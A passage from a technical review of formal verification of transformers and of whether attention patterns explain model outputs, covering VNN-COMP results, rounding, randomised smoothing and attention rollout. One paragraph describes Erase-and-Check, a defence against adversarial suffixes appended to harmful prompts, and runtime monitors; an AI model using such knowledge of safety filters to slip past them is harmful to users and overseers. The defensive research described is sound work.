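with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights sum to one. Scores of 0.4 and 0 give weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 1 and 0.

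Because sparsemax is piecewise linear, a solver can represent it with binary variables, some to sort the scores and others to mark which scores receive positive weight. The ReLUs need similar variables. The products of queries with keys and of weights with values remain as quadratic constraints, so the result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. Its solution is the closest input that changes the predicted label, which gives the exact robust radius instead of a lower bound.

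Liao and colleagues used a one-layer model that predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane. The input has ten time steps with 14 measurements each, and they let only the last step vary. Even so, the program had about 2,500 binary variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic constraints. With a one-hour time limit, the solver averaged 2,367 seconds over five inputs. Tightening the ranges for the sparsemax weights and searching outwards from the original input reduced the average to 223 seconds.

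They then compared five such transformers with five feed-forward networks of similar size, using 20 inputs for each. All 100 tests on the feed-forward networks proved robustness at a radius of 0.01, but only 69 of the 100 on the transformers did. In a separate comparison of one model of each type, the transformer was slightly more accurate (98.3% versus 97.5%).

Liao and colleagues point out that their networks have only about 1,600 neurons and that they used a single dataset. The method does not cover softmax, because a finite number of linear pieces cannot represent its exponential exactly. In their accuracy tests, sparsemax models did about as well as softmax models, but a proof for one does not carry over to the other. They also simplified layer normalisation.

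### Why verifiers avoid layer normalisation

Layer normalisation can greatly amplify small changes when the entries of a vector are nearly equal. In the vector $(1, 0, -1)$, raising the middle entry by 0.01 raises its normalised value by about 0.008. In $(0.01, 0, -0.01)$, the same change raises it by 0.71, ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero. A perturbation region that includes vectors with very small variance therefore gives a wide output range even before the verifier adds any error.

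Before the learned gain and bias are applied, the $d$ normalised entries sum to zero and their squares sum to at most $d$, whatever the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that no entry can therefore exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in size. In the earlier example with three entries, this lowers the upper limit from 3.67 to 1.41, close to the true value of 1.225. The limit rarely helps in GPT-2 small, where it is 27.7 but the entries have a root-mean-square size of about 1.

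Many studies change the model instead. Liao and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation in layer normalization, as Shi and colleagues had done in their 2020 verifier. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies models that read text in images, also omits it. The remaining operation is linear, so a verifier can handle it without relaxation.

Batch normalisation is another possible substitute. During training, it uses the mean and variance of each entry over a batch of examples. After training, it uses stored values that do not depend on the input, so it too is a linear map plus a constant.

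Removing the division from layer normalisation had little effect on accuracy in these studies. Shi and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy on Yelp and slightly higher accuracy on SST. Liao and colleagues' one-layer sparsemax model reached 98.0% accuracy with standard layer normalisation, 98.3% without the division and 98.3% with no normalisation. But these models have only a few layers, so the results do not show that a deep language model would train as well without the division.

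A certificate for a modified model proves nothing about the original. The two models compute different functions and usually have different trained weights, and similar accuracy does not imply similar robustness. Removing the division from layer normalisation also removes the fixed limit on the size of the vectors that each attention head receives, which is one reason to expect attention's sensitivity to be bounded. A developer can use such a certificate by deploying the modified model. For an existing model with standard layer normalisation, the verifier has to bound the division.

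## Which transformers and properties can current verifiers handle?

The annual VNN-COMP competition includes a vision transformer benchmark, which allows direct comparison of how different tools handle attention. Its networks use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, so verifiers do not have to bound a division by the standard deviation.

### The vision-transformer benchmark

The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark in 2023, and Ladner and colleagues report the results for 2026. Its two networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs. One has two layers and cuts each image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team kept them small because vision transformers are hard to verify. They classify 59.8% and 62.2% of unperturbed test images correctly.

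The property is local robustness, which means that the predicted class must stay the same when each of the image's 3,072 colour values may change by up to 1/255. That is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image and too small to see, but the allowed changes can still produce up to $3^{3072}$ digital images, or roughly $10^{1466}$.

The team removed every test image for which a strong attack found a misclassification or that a basic CROWN-style method could verify. It then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network and set a limit of 100 seconds per image. The results therefore describe the harder cases and do not give the share of all test images that a tool can certify.

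| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 0 | 89 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 0 | 130 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 0 | 137 |
| n2v | 20 | 0 | 180 |

The organisers penalised no answers on this benchmark, but that is weak evidence that the answers are right. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a counterexample, and the selection had removed nearly every image for which an attack could find one. The α,β-CROWN team warns that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

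ACT's perfect score therefore needs independent confirmation. On a benchmark of convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, ACT proved 35 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks for a wrong verdict or a missing counterexample. These results don't show that ACT's 200 proofs are wrong, since all 200 properties may be true. The competition's SoundnessBench benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, but its networks have no attention.

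Excluding ACT, the best result is 61.5%. Under the same time limit, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of cases on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose networks have at least 30 times as many parameters. The proposers had filtered out the easy cases there too. The comparison is rough because the networks and their training differ, but it fits the theoretical reasons to expect attention to be harder to verify.

Parameter count matters less when few inputs vary. Another benchmark contains image generators, some of them vision transformers, that have 500,000 to 68 million parameters but take only five numbers as input. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled 20 of its 21 cases. Fewer inputs mean fewer regions to check when a verifier splits the input ranges, since halving every range gives 32 regions for five inputs and $2^{3072}$ for 3,072.

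### Which tools accept attention

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. Eight listed the vision-transformer benchmark among their entries, and six of those solved at least one case. The other two, NNV and SuperSimple, solved none. SuperSimple is a deliberately simple baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It ran without a GPU, so its failure may partly reflect a lack of computing power.

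Of the five tools that did not enter, Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, and nnenum verifies ReLU networks. CORA also did not enter, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it to verify language models, so a missing entry does not prove that a tool cannot handle attention.

A benchmark needs votes from at least half of the participants to enter the competition's regular track. The vision transformer benchmark received enough votes, although fewer than half of the tools solved any of its cases. One overview table in the report by Ladner and colleagues lists it in the extended track, which is for less popular benchmarks, but it appears in the regular track in the report's statistics and results.

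*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. α,β-CROWN came first, as it did in 2026. Half the tools with results on vision transformers in 2026 (ACT, Vibecheck and n2v) were not in the 2025 ranking. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second overall in 2026. The number of capable tools has grown, but the 2026 competition still used the small networks from 2023.

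### Verified transformers

The table lists the main results so far. The last column gives the part of the model each proof covers, which matters more than the model's name.

| Model | Property | What may vary | Method | Proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifiers, 1 to 3 layers | label stays the same | one word's vector, in an $\ell_2$ ball | linear bounds (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) | whole model, simplified layer normalisation |
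| Sentiment classifiers, up to 6 layers, and TinyBERT, 4 layers | label stays the same | one word's vector, in an $\ell_1$ ball | BuFFeT (Liu and colleagues) | whole model |
| Text classifiers, long sequences | label stays the same | every word, replaced by any listed synonym | zonotopes (Bonaert and colleagues) | whole model |
| Lane-departure predictor, 1 layer, about 1,600 neurons | exact robust radius | the last of ten time steps | exact optimisation with sparsemax (Liao and colleagues) | whole model, simplified layer normalisation |
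| Vision transformers, 2 and 3 layers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | class stays the same | every colour value, by 1/255 | bound propagation with splitting (Ladner and colleagues) | whole model, batch normalisation |
| Clothing classifiers, 1 block | class stays the same | every pixel, by 0.01 to 0.03 | CROWN with an exact softmax step (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi) | whole model, no normalisation |
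| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | limit on a head's output in one direction | each normalised token, by 0.1% to 2% of its length | second-order certificate (Ataei) | single head |
| GPT-2 small and medium | an attention finding at one query position | a small neighbourhood of one input | polynomial zonotopes (*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*) | individual heads in the first two layers |

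The GPT-2 results in the last row should be read with caution. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that its method certified 85.4% of 480 combinations of text, head and position at a radius of 0.005, versus 8.5% for interval bounds and 0.2% for CROWN. But sampling and attacks found only 44.8% of the cases stable. If both figures measured the same property, the certificates could not be sound, because an attack cannot succeed on a case that has been proved stable. Both figures can be right only if the certificate and the attack tested different conditions, and then they are not directly comparable. On GPT-2 medium, sampling found no counterexample to any certificate.

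### Generation, long inputs and deployed language models

A robustness certificate covers one pass through the network, but a chatbot runs the network once for every token it produces and feeds each token back in. If the model always picks the most likely token, a verifier could prove that a whole answer stays the same by certifying each step. For an answer of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would have to show that the chosen token scores higher than each alternative at every step, which is about five million comparisons. If the verifier can't certify a step, it has to follow more than one possible next token. Two options at each of 20 steps give about a million continuations.

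Another way to check generated text is model checking, which explores the possible runs of a system and tests a logical formula on them. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses formulas in PCTL, a logic for statements about probability, such as "the chance of ever reaching a forbidden word is below 1%". The main restriction is that the check is bounded, so it explores only a limited part of the possible runs.

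Input length is another limit. The two networks in the competition take 4 and 16 patches as input, and the longest input among the image models that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested is 49 patches. Ataei's greedy certificate handles a million keys, but only for one head whose score intervals are already known.

Standard layer normalisation adds to the problem because it divides by a number that depends on the input, and a verifier has to bound that division. RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean, also requires this. Language models in use have one or the other, but many of the whole-model proofs in the table rely on a network that simplifies, replaces or omits standard layer normalisation.

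The benchmark's models are also much smaller than real language models. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has over 1,600 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers. None of the results in the table is a robustness proof for all of GPT-2, let alone for a current chatbot. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal by NeuralSAT's developers for representing sets of values when verifying large GPT models.

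### Proofs in real numbers, programs in floating point

Most certificates assume exact real arithmetic, but floating-point rounding affects both the verifier and the network. Rounding errors in the verifier can push a computed lower bound slightly above the true minimum, so that a false property appears proved. Even an exact proof describes an idealised network, while the deployed program computes a slightly different function.

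Rounding can make attention weights depend on the order in which a program adds numbers. Suppose one key has score 0 and a million others have score −17. Each of the others contributes $e^{-17} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ to the softmax's denominator, so the exact sum is about 1.041 and the first key's weight is 0.960. If a program in 32-bit arithmetic starts from 1 and adds the small terms one at a time, each term is too small to change the running total, so the sum stays at 1 and the first key gets a weight of 1. Adding the small terms first gives nearly the right answer.

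Interval arithmetic closes the first gap by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It takes extra time, and most published results don't use it. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state their theorems for real numbers and ran their main experiments in ordinary floating point, with separate interval checks for the softmax step. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for floating-point error when it runs on a CPU, but they chose a machine with a GPU for the 2026 competition.

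To close the second gap, a developer could bound the network's rounding error and require a certified margin larger than that bound. In a small model, a margin of 0.5 would probably be large enough, but a margin of $10^{-7}$ might not be.

VNN-COMP had to change its rules because of such borderline cases. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly different one, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly. If its output meets them only within the tolerance, the tool that found it still earns its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that proved the property.

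Programming mistakes are a bigger worry than rounding. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties on the regular track, 86 of them on a single benchmark. Unlike a counterexample, a proof currently has to be taken on trust. Ladner and colleagues say that, in the long term, tools should output proofs that another program can check.

### Statistical guarantees

Methods that only run the model, without analysing its weights, can handle much larger networks. Randomised smoothing is the best known. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most frequent class. Let $p$ be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy receives that class. The smoothed prediction then stays the same for every input within Euclidean distance

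$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary, for which moving the input straight towards the boundary by $R$ lowers the probability to one half. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a probability of 0.99 gives a radius of 0.58, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.06.

The formula does not depend on the architecture, so softmax and layer normalisation cause no difficulty. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to a single run of the original network. Because $p$ is estimated by sampling, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. More noise gives larger radii but usually lowers accuracy. Each prediction also requires many runs. Noise cannot be added directly to words, so some versions for text delete or replace words at random.

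Other methods support claims about a distribution of inputs instead of a region. If 3,000 prompts drawn independently from a distribution produce no failure, the failure rate on that distribution is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, since $0.999^{3000}$ is just under 0.05. Such a result can apply to a model of any size. It gives little protection against an attacker, who chooses prompts deliberately and needs only one that fails. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers a million prompts a day would fail about once a day.

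Some competition tools can produce both proofs and probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues describe a mode of NNV based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a sample of errors to compute a bound for new cases. This mode scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. n2v has a similar mode, so some of its 20 results on vision transformers may not be proofs.

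Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list further approaches for large language models, none of which analyses the transformer itself. Erase-and-Check, by Kumar and colleagues, uses a safety filter to detect harmful prompts. To guard against added suffixes of up to $d$ tokens, it removes between 0 and $d$ tokens from the end of the prompt, runs the filter on each resulting version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt, one of these versions is the original. This gives a worst-case guarantee that the procedure catches the attack, provided the filter flags the original. Runtime monitors such as AgentSpec check a system's actions against explicit rules while it runs.

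### Is robustness the right property?

Critics object that a small ball around an input doesn't capture the changes people care about. A photograph taken from a slightly different angle, for example, lies far outside a ball that lets each pixel change by one brightness step. The mismatch is worse for language, because most points in a ball around a word's vector correspond to no word, and a paraphrase may change the length and order of the whole sentence. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argued in 2022 that language researchers had adopted a notion of robustness designed for images, and that they should instead test whether a model is stable under changes that preserve meaning.

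Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues respond by building regions from sentences and their variants. For their competition benchmark, safeNLP, they took sentences from two areas where errors matter: questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and medical queries. They generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning, used the transformer Sentence-BERT to turn each sentence and variant into a single vector, and drew the smallest box containing these vectors. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

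Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662. However, the classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs don't cover the transformer that produces the vectors. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The regions are closer to what people mean by robustness, but the link between region and meaning still depends on sampling.

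A second objection, which is harder to answer with better regions, is that verification needs an exact property and nobody has written a formula for harmlessness. Whether a reply is harmful can depend on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language that the competition introduced in 2026, can express properties that relate several networks or several runs of one network. That helps with properties people can define, such as monotonicity, but harmlessness would still need a definition.

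One response is to prove narrower properties. Casadio and colleagues point to European legislation that requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. This requirement is much easier to specify than harmlessness. They also suggest that small verified models could filter inputs for larger systems. The guarantee would then cover the filter's decisions on specified inputs, and the larger model would not need to be verified. An unsafe input outside the specification could still get through.

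Proponents of "guaranteed safe AI", a programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024, want to specify an AI system's acceptable effects rather than its acceptable outputs. They propose to combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the system's actions meet the specification within the world model. For a system that controls a power grid, for example, the specification could limit voltages and loads. Such a proof does not have to account for every sentence the system might produce, but its value depends on how accurate the world model is. For a system that advises millions of people, the world model would have to predict how they respond.

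## Do attention weights explain a model's output?

A certificate can guarantee a prediction without showing how the model reached it. Attention patterns seem to show this directly, often through a heatmap that colours each word by the weight a head gives it. If a film-review classifier puts most of its attention weight on "waste", readers may conclude that this word made the classifier label the review negative.

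The token with the largest attention weight may not contribute the most to a head's output, because the output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose one token has weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. The first contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.5.

A heatmap can also mislead by labeling each position with its input word. After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from other positions, so a head in layer 8 that attends to the position of "waste" may be retrieving information that earlier layers moved there from elsewhere in the sentence.

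Different attention patterns can also give the same output. With values 1, 0 and −1, the patterns (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) both give 0. In GPT-2 small, fixing a head's output gives 64 equations that the weights must satisfy, and the weights must also sum to one, which adds another. So when a head reads from more than 65 tokens, infinitely many patterns produce exactly the same output.

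### The dispute over recurrent models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. They mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. None of their models was a transformer. The tasks included classifying sentiment and news topics, identifying diagnoses from hospital records, and answering questions.

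Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance: the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and the change in output after removing the word. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the model with an LSTM before the attention layer, average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for word removal. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers the correlations because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others.

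They then kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. For one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that differed from the originals by almost the maximum possible amount. Patients whom the model classified as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words in their records reveal the diagnosis.

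In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations are possible.

They proposed four tests, again on LSTMs:

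- Replace the learned weights with equal weights, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
- Train the same model from several random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Give the weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context, to see whether they help it.
- Train an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible.

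The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are at most 1.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, its own weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
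| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On two news tasks, using equal attention weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks as unsuitable for testing whether attention explains a model's output. Training from different random starting points hardly changed the weights on SST but changed them a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative patterns that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

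The adversaries support part of the original claim by showing that a model can predict equally well with clearly different attention weights. On IMDb, one such adversary reached an F1 score of 0.906. The simple model usually performed poorly when guided by an adversary's weights, although the weights of the adversaries in the last column differed more from the original than those of the best-performing adversaries.

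The simple-model test shows that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and they caution against treating attention as the one faithful account. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) applied a different standard, whether attention helps people understand a model, and its human studies found that it did not.

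### Tracing attention back to the input

Transformers have many attention layers, so the problem of wrong labels is more serious. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the original tokens. Both start by averaging the attention patterns of all heads in a layer into a matrix $A$. To account for the residual connection, they then give half the weight to each position's own vector:

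$$\hat A = \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across layers. This is equivalent to multiplying the weights along each path from a token to a later position and adding up the products.

For example, take three tokens and two layers, and treat very small weights as zero. In layer 1, position 2 puts weight 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on position 3, while the other positions attend only to themselves. In layer 2, position 1 attends only to position 2. After the adjustment, position 1 takes 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from position 2, which in turn took 0.6 from token 2 and 0.4 from token 3. Rollout therefore gives position 1 the following shares:

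$$\text{token 1: } 0.5, \qquad \text{token 2: } 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3, \qquad \text{token 3: } 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$$

The raw pattern in layer 2 shows only position 2.

Attention flow treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow between a token and a later position. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, the flows are 0.5 for token 1, 0.5 for token 2 and 0.4 for token 3. Flows do not have to sum to one, because the method computes each separately.

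Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared attention in the last layer with gradients and with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" token. They repeated the gradient comparison on a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The table gives average rank correlations.

| Model and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
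|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, word replacement | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both methods helped a lot on the small model but very little on DistilBERT. One weakness is that they give the residual connection a fixed half share, when the true balance depends on the lengths of the vectors, which neither method measures. Without this fixed share, the example would give token 2 a share of 0.2 and token 3 a share of 0.8, which reverses their order. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both methods are biased towards early tokens in models with a causal mask, since every later position can attend to them.

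Rollout also gives the same map regardless of which class is being explained. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) therefore combines a relevance score for each head with gradients for a chosen class. Its evaluation left out attention flow because it takes too long to compute.

### Including the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for small value vectors by measuring the length of what each token adds to the head's output. In the notation used earlier, this is

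$$\|a_{ij}\, N z_j\|$$

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this method to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that many BERT heads put large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, and that changing these weights hardly affected predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed vector $N z_j$ tends to be short where its weight is large. The rank correlation between length and weight was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the view that a head attends to the separator when it has no useful information to add.

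BERT also reduces the influence of common words through these vectors. Rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight has almost no relation to its frequency (0.06).

In a German-to-English translation model, attention from the translation to the source sentence can be used to match words between the two. In the best layer, matching by attention weight had an error rate of 29.8% and matching by vector length had an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 28.4% for a standard word-alignment program.

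However, the correction ignores direction. Two long contributions cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long contribution may point in a direction that later layers do not use.

### Changing the pattern instead of reading it

An intervention tests whether the output depends on the information a head takes from a token. In attention knockout, the experimenter sets the token's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes zero, and the softmax redistributes the removed weight among the other tokens.

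In the earlier two-key head, whose output is 0.762, knocking out the first key changes the output to −1. Deleting only that key's contribution would leave −0.119. The knockout has a larger effect because it also gives the second key more weight, so knockout experiments need a control. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses attention patterns only to find candidate heads that link a cultural item to an identity. It then cuts the attention from that identity to the item and, as a control, the attention from an unrelated identity to the same item. If the heads link that specific identity to the item, only the first cut should weaken the model's preference.

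Knockouts can also separate different uses of the same attention. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies a learned vector that stores a whole text and receives 20% to 60% of the attention in some middle layers of a language model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the study blocked attention to this vector in one layer at a time, then in growing groups of layers. Because a layer might matter for one task and not the other, it measured both how well the model could reproduce the text and how well it did on a separate reasoning benchmark.

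*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) also combines attention patterns with interventions. It multiplies each attention weight by the length of the corresponding token's value vector, and then by the effect that patching the head has on the prediction. Even a token with a high attention weight therefore gets a low score if the head has little effect.

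Interventions on whole heads are harder to interpret when one head has several functions. Kadem and Zheng point out that ablating such a head may show that it matters without showing which function the model needed.

### Evidence from current models

Recent work on language models has found large gaps between attention and causal effect. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a small transformer trained on a number-theory task, whose input has one position for each whole number. High attention was a correct sign that primes matter, but it did not show which ones. The positions for 11 and 13 received the most attention, but in patching tests 31 had the largest effect despite receiving almost no attention, and 11 was not among the top ten.

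*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In difficult cases, the forbidden word received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model used it and 1.2% when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how removing text affects different models' answers to yes-or-no questions. The models' median agreement score on these effects fell from 0.451 when whole sentences were removed to 0.168 when single words were removed, but the agreement between their attention maps hardly changed. Similar attention is therefore weak evidence that two models depend on the same words.

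Attention can still help predict a token's importance when a program learns to combine many heads. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) trained a small network on how much attention each reasoning token receives at every head of Llama 3.1 8B. On 1,000 new maths problems, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual likelihood after deleting each token. But the network had learned from deletion results on 200 other problems, which a person looking at a heatmap does not have.

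Vision studies often use deletion and insertion tests. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a deletion test as removing the most important parts of an image first and measuring how fast the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores those parts. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) takes the score for removing the least important patches first and subtracts the score for removing the most important first, so higher results are better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, compared with 0.34 to 0.38 for three other methods. On VOC photographs, it scored 0.15, compared with 0.40 to 0.46.

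*GLIMPSE* (2025) found that rollout did worse than raw attention in models that process both images and text. Maps of where people looked were a better guide than either to what these models needed.

Some results favour attention. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that attention rollout on a small vision transformer had less than half the deletion score (lower is better) of explanations for convolutional networks. But the comparison varied the model as well as the explanation method, so the lower score may only mean that the transformer loses confidence faster when part of an image is missing. Training can also make attention more faithful. *CAMAL* (2026) trains attention to focus on regions that people have marked as relevant, and it scored 35.3% higher than an earlier method on the insertion test.

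Deletion tests can also mislead. If a model has never seen images with blank patches, its confidence may fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the missing patches were unimportant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a faithful explanation to predict the effects only of the kinds of interventions that the model encountered in training.

### What a pattern does establish

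For one head, one layer and one input, the attention pattern gives the exact proportions in which the head mixed its value vectors. These proportions are part of the model's computation, so they need no further test. A weight near zero means the head took almost nothing directly from that position, unless the value vector was unusually long. The token may still have had an indirect influence, as in the rollout example, where position 1 never attends to position 3 but receives information from token 3 through position 2.

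The attention pattern does not show what the value vectors contained or why the head produced those weights. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attention score is a single number that hides how the query and key interacted. The pattern also does not show what happened to the head's output afterwards, since later heads and feed-forward layers can amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused.

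## How can one explain why a head attends where it does?

A head's attention pattern comes from its scores, which it computes from the vectors at two positions and its query-key matrix $M$. In the first block, these vectors contain only the tokens and their positions. If one ignores position and normalisation, one can therefore calculate the score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary from the weights alone. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this gives a table of about 2.5 billion scores. In later blocks, the vectors also contain the outputs of earlier layers, so a table of token pairs is no longer enough to explain the pattern.

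### The induction head

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. When a text contains A B and later A again, the head attends from the second A to B and raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in small attention-only models in 2021. It needs two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it. At the position of B, it writes a record of A into the residual stream.
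2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the records of previous tokens, so the key at B matches.
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads the token B at that position and raises its logit.

Suppose that in the text A B C A, the key at B matches the query and scores 4, while the other three keys score 0. The head then puts 95% of its attention weight on B.

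This behaviour is visible in the weights. Write $e_t$ for the vector of token $t$ and $N'$ for the output-value matrix of the earlier head. If that head puts all its weight on the previous token, the vector at B contains $e_B + N'e_A$, and the score from the second A contains

$$e_A^\top M e_B + e_A^\top M N' e_A$$

The second term compares A with itself. If $e_t^\top M N' e_u$ is much larger for identical tokens than for different ones, the two heads together detect repetition. They can do so even for a pair A B that never occurred in training.

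Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, which they measured as the fall in a model's loss at later tokens in a text. During training, the heads formed when this measure suddenly improved. The evidence included interventions for small attention-only models but was mostly correlational for larger models with feed-forward layers.

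### A score is a sum over pairs of features

The induction head is unusually simple because one comparison dominates its score. In general, the vector at each position is a sum of many features. If $z_i = \sum_a f_a$ on the query side and $z_j = \sum_b g_b$ on the key side, then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a^\top M g_b$$

With 50 features on each side, the sum has 2,500 terms. A query-side feature contributes only through its pairs with key-side features, so listing the important words or features on each side separately doesn't explain the score. Since only score differences affect the attention pattern, an explanation has to identify the pairs that make one key score higher than the others.

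Lee and colleagues look for the pairs behind a feature that the researcher chooses in advance, such as a word's category. They collect queries along with keys that match them in this feature and keys that do not, keeping other properties the same where possible. They then average the products of query and key entries for each group and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

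For example, let the query be $(a, b)$, the matching key $(a, c)$ and the other key $(-a, c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. $\Delta C$ then has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the feature lies in the first entry of both vectors. In a trained head, a feature rarely lies in a single entry. Lee and colleagues therefore apply singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each with a strength, a direction on the query side and a direction on the key side. The number of terms with substantial strength gives the number of dimensions the feature occupies.

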